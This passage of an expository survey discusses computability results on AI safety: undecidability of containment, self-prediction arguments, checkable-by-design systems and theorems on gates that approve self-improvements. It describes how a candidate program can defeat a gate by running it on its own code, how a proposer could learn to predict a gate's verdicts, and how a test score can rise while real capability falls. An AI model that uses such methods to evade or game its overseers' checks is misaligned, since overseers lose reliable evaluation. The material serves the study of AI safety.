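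The extra assumption is also too weak for the conclusion. An interpreter that runs any program it is given but has no access to files can simulate a universal machine, yet we can prove that it never deletes a file. For a single machine's harmfulness to be undecidable in the way the proof requires, the machine must be set up to run arbitrary programs and do harm if they halt, not just be able to run them.

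In a related reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argue that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that they need to check only particular programs, not all programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

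Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected restricted programs because they thought a machine would need a general programming language and the state of the world as input to help with epidemics or climate change. Their theorem doesn't support this judgment.

They also claim that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only questions about input-output behaviour. Intelligence may also depend on speed, since we might not call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. Containment may depend on whether a machine ever holds secret information in its memory, even if it erases the information before producing any output. Fox concludes that it is still open whether intelligence and containment are decidable. His objection doesn't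 affect the theorem about harm, which uses the halting problem directly.

### Is it paradoxical to predict an intelligent system?

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the containment theorem is too general to rule out safe AI. No method can recognise every program that works as a calculator, they point out, but engineers still build reliable calculators. They offer a different argument, which is meant to apply to each highly intelligent system separately:

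1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any computational method that is sufficiently simpler than itself.
3. An algorithm that predicts whether the system is safe must be simpler than the system.
4. The system could therefore use the algorithm to find out in advance how its deliberation about harmful actions will end. This contradicts step 1, so no such algorithm exists.

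They support step 1 by appealing to intuition. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and they think you can't get the result without weighing them. But a safety predictor doesn't need the whole result. A woman in a vegetarian restaurant can be certain that she won't order beef and still have to weigh her reasons for choosing the soup or the curry. Likewise, an AI system that has no access to files could know that it will never delete a file, even if it doesn't know what it will do instead.

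Steps 2 and 3 assume that the system can easily use a simple algorithm. But an algorithm that is simple to write down can take a very long time to run. The deletion checker with a 1,000-step limit is a short program, but a program that has to act by step 900 can't finish running it.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss three ways around their argument. The first is a predictor that gives probabilities. They accept that people can predict their own choices this way, for example by being fairly confident that they won't have ice cream for dinner, but they say the stakes are too high to rely on probabilities without proven margins of error. The other two are to build a system that can't run its own predictor, or a predictor that is more complex than the system without being intelligent. They doubt that anyone knows how to do either. The checker on a computer a hundred times faster than the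 program's is a small example of both, but it simulates the program's whole run, which would hardly be practical for an AI system that acts in the world for years.

They say that their assumptions might be wrong and that the argument shouldn't discourage safety research. Their more modest conclusion, that developers have the burden of showing that a highly intelligent system is safe, doesn't depend on the paradox.

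### Systems that are checkable by design

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs suit its inputs by some chosen standard. They propose building models from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, and requiring every model to stop after a finite number of steps. Alignment would then be guaranteed by the model's design instead of tested afterwards.

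This avoids the theorem, because the detector no longer has to judge arbitrary programs. The hard part is then choosing the operations and the standard. Two operations that are harmless alone can do harm together, as when one reads a private file and the other sends an email, so the proof must also cover combinations of operations.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that limiting a system to finite, halting configurations isn't enough. An algorithm can check each configuration in principle, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. But a system that rewrites itself might move to any other finite configuration, and no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. This follows from Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which says that no program can list exactly the logical statements that hold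 in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell for every self-modifying system whether its next change will keep it safe. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

The last step goes too far, because we can still certify some things about a program whose behaviour can keep changing for ever. Suppose a program replaces itself every day with any new program, but always runs the new one inside the interpreter that has no access to files. We can certify today that it will never delete a file. Gumbau Mezquita counts shields like this as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. This sacrifice is small, because the program loses only its access to files, but "never does harm" would be much harder to enforce this way.

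### Programs that judge improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves. A detector, called a gate in the paper, approves or rejects each new version. It might be a set of tests or an automated reviewer. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. A sound gate approves only improvements, and a complete gate approves all of them.

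Their first theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete. The recursion theorem supplies a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the current version scores 0, the gate is wrong either way. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The gate is a program that always stops.
- It must be right about every current version and every candidate, including candidates that contain the gate.
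- The score depends only on what a program does, however long it takes.
- Some possible behaviour scores higher than some other.

Moser and colleagues say this nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their second theorem covers an easier task, in which a search program is given the proposer's code and only has to return one improvement, if any exists. The proposer's first candidate runs the search program, then outputs 0 if the search returned that candidate and 1 otherwise. All the other candidates are copies of the current version, which scores 0. If the search returns the first candidate, that candidate is not an improvement, and otherwise the search misses the only improvement.

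A sound gate is easy to build if it is allowed to miss improvements. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. For example, proving that a candidate beats the current version may first require proving that the current version never halts.

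Adding randomness to the gate doesn't avoid this limit. If a randomised gate always stops and is wrong at most a third of the time on each pair of programs, a deterministic program can try all its possible coin tosses and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist.

Hiding the gate's code stops a proposer from building the candidate used in the proof. Moser and colleagues reply that the candidate still exists, so the gate isn't right about every program. They add that a proposer who sees enough of the gate's decisions may learn to predict them. Both points are correct, but someone who runs a gate mainly needs it to be right about the candidates it receives. The theorems also don't apply to gates that consult a person, though this isn't evidence that a person would judge better.

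Their third theorem shows that if the search tests a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps each, and also limits the time for producing them, it can find an improvement whenever one appears within those limits. A candidate that runs the whole search inside itself can't finish within T steps, so it scores 0 and the search correctly passes over it.

But a program can then improve on the test while getting worse overall. Suppose the first version solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each new version solves one more of these tasks quickly but can no longer solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate correctly approved every update by its own measure, and no version read the gate's code or reacted to its verdict. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from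 time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the gap could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.
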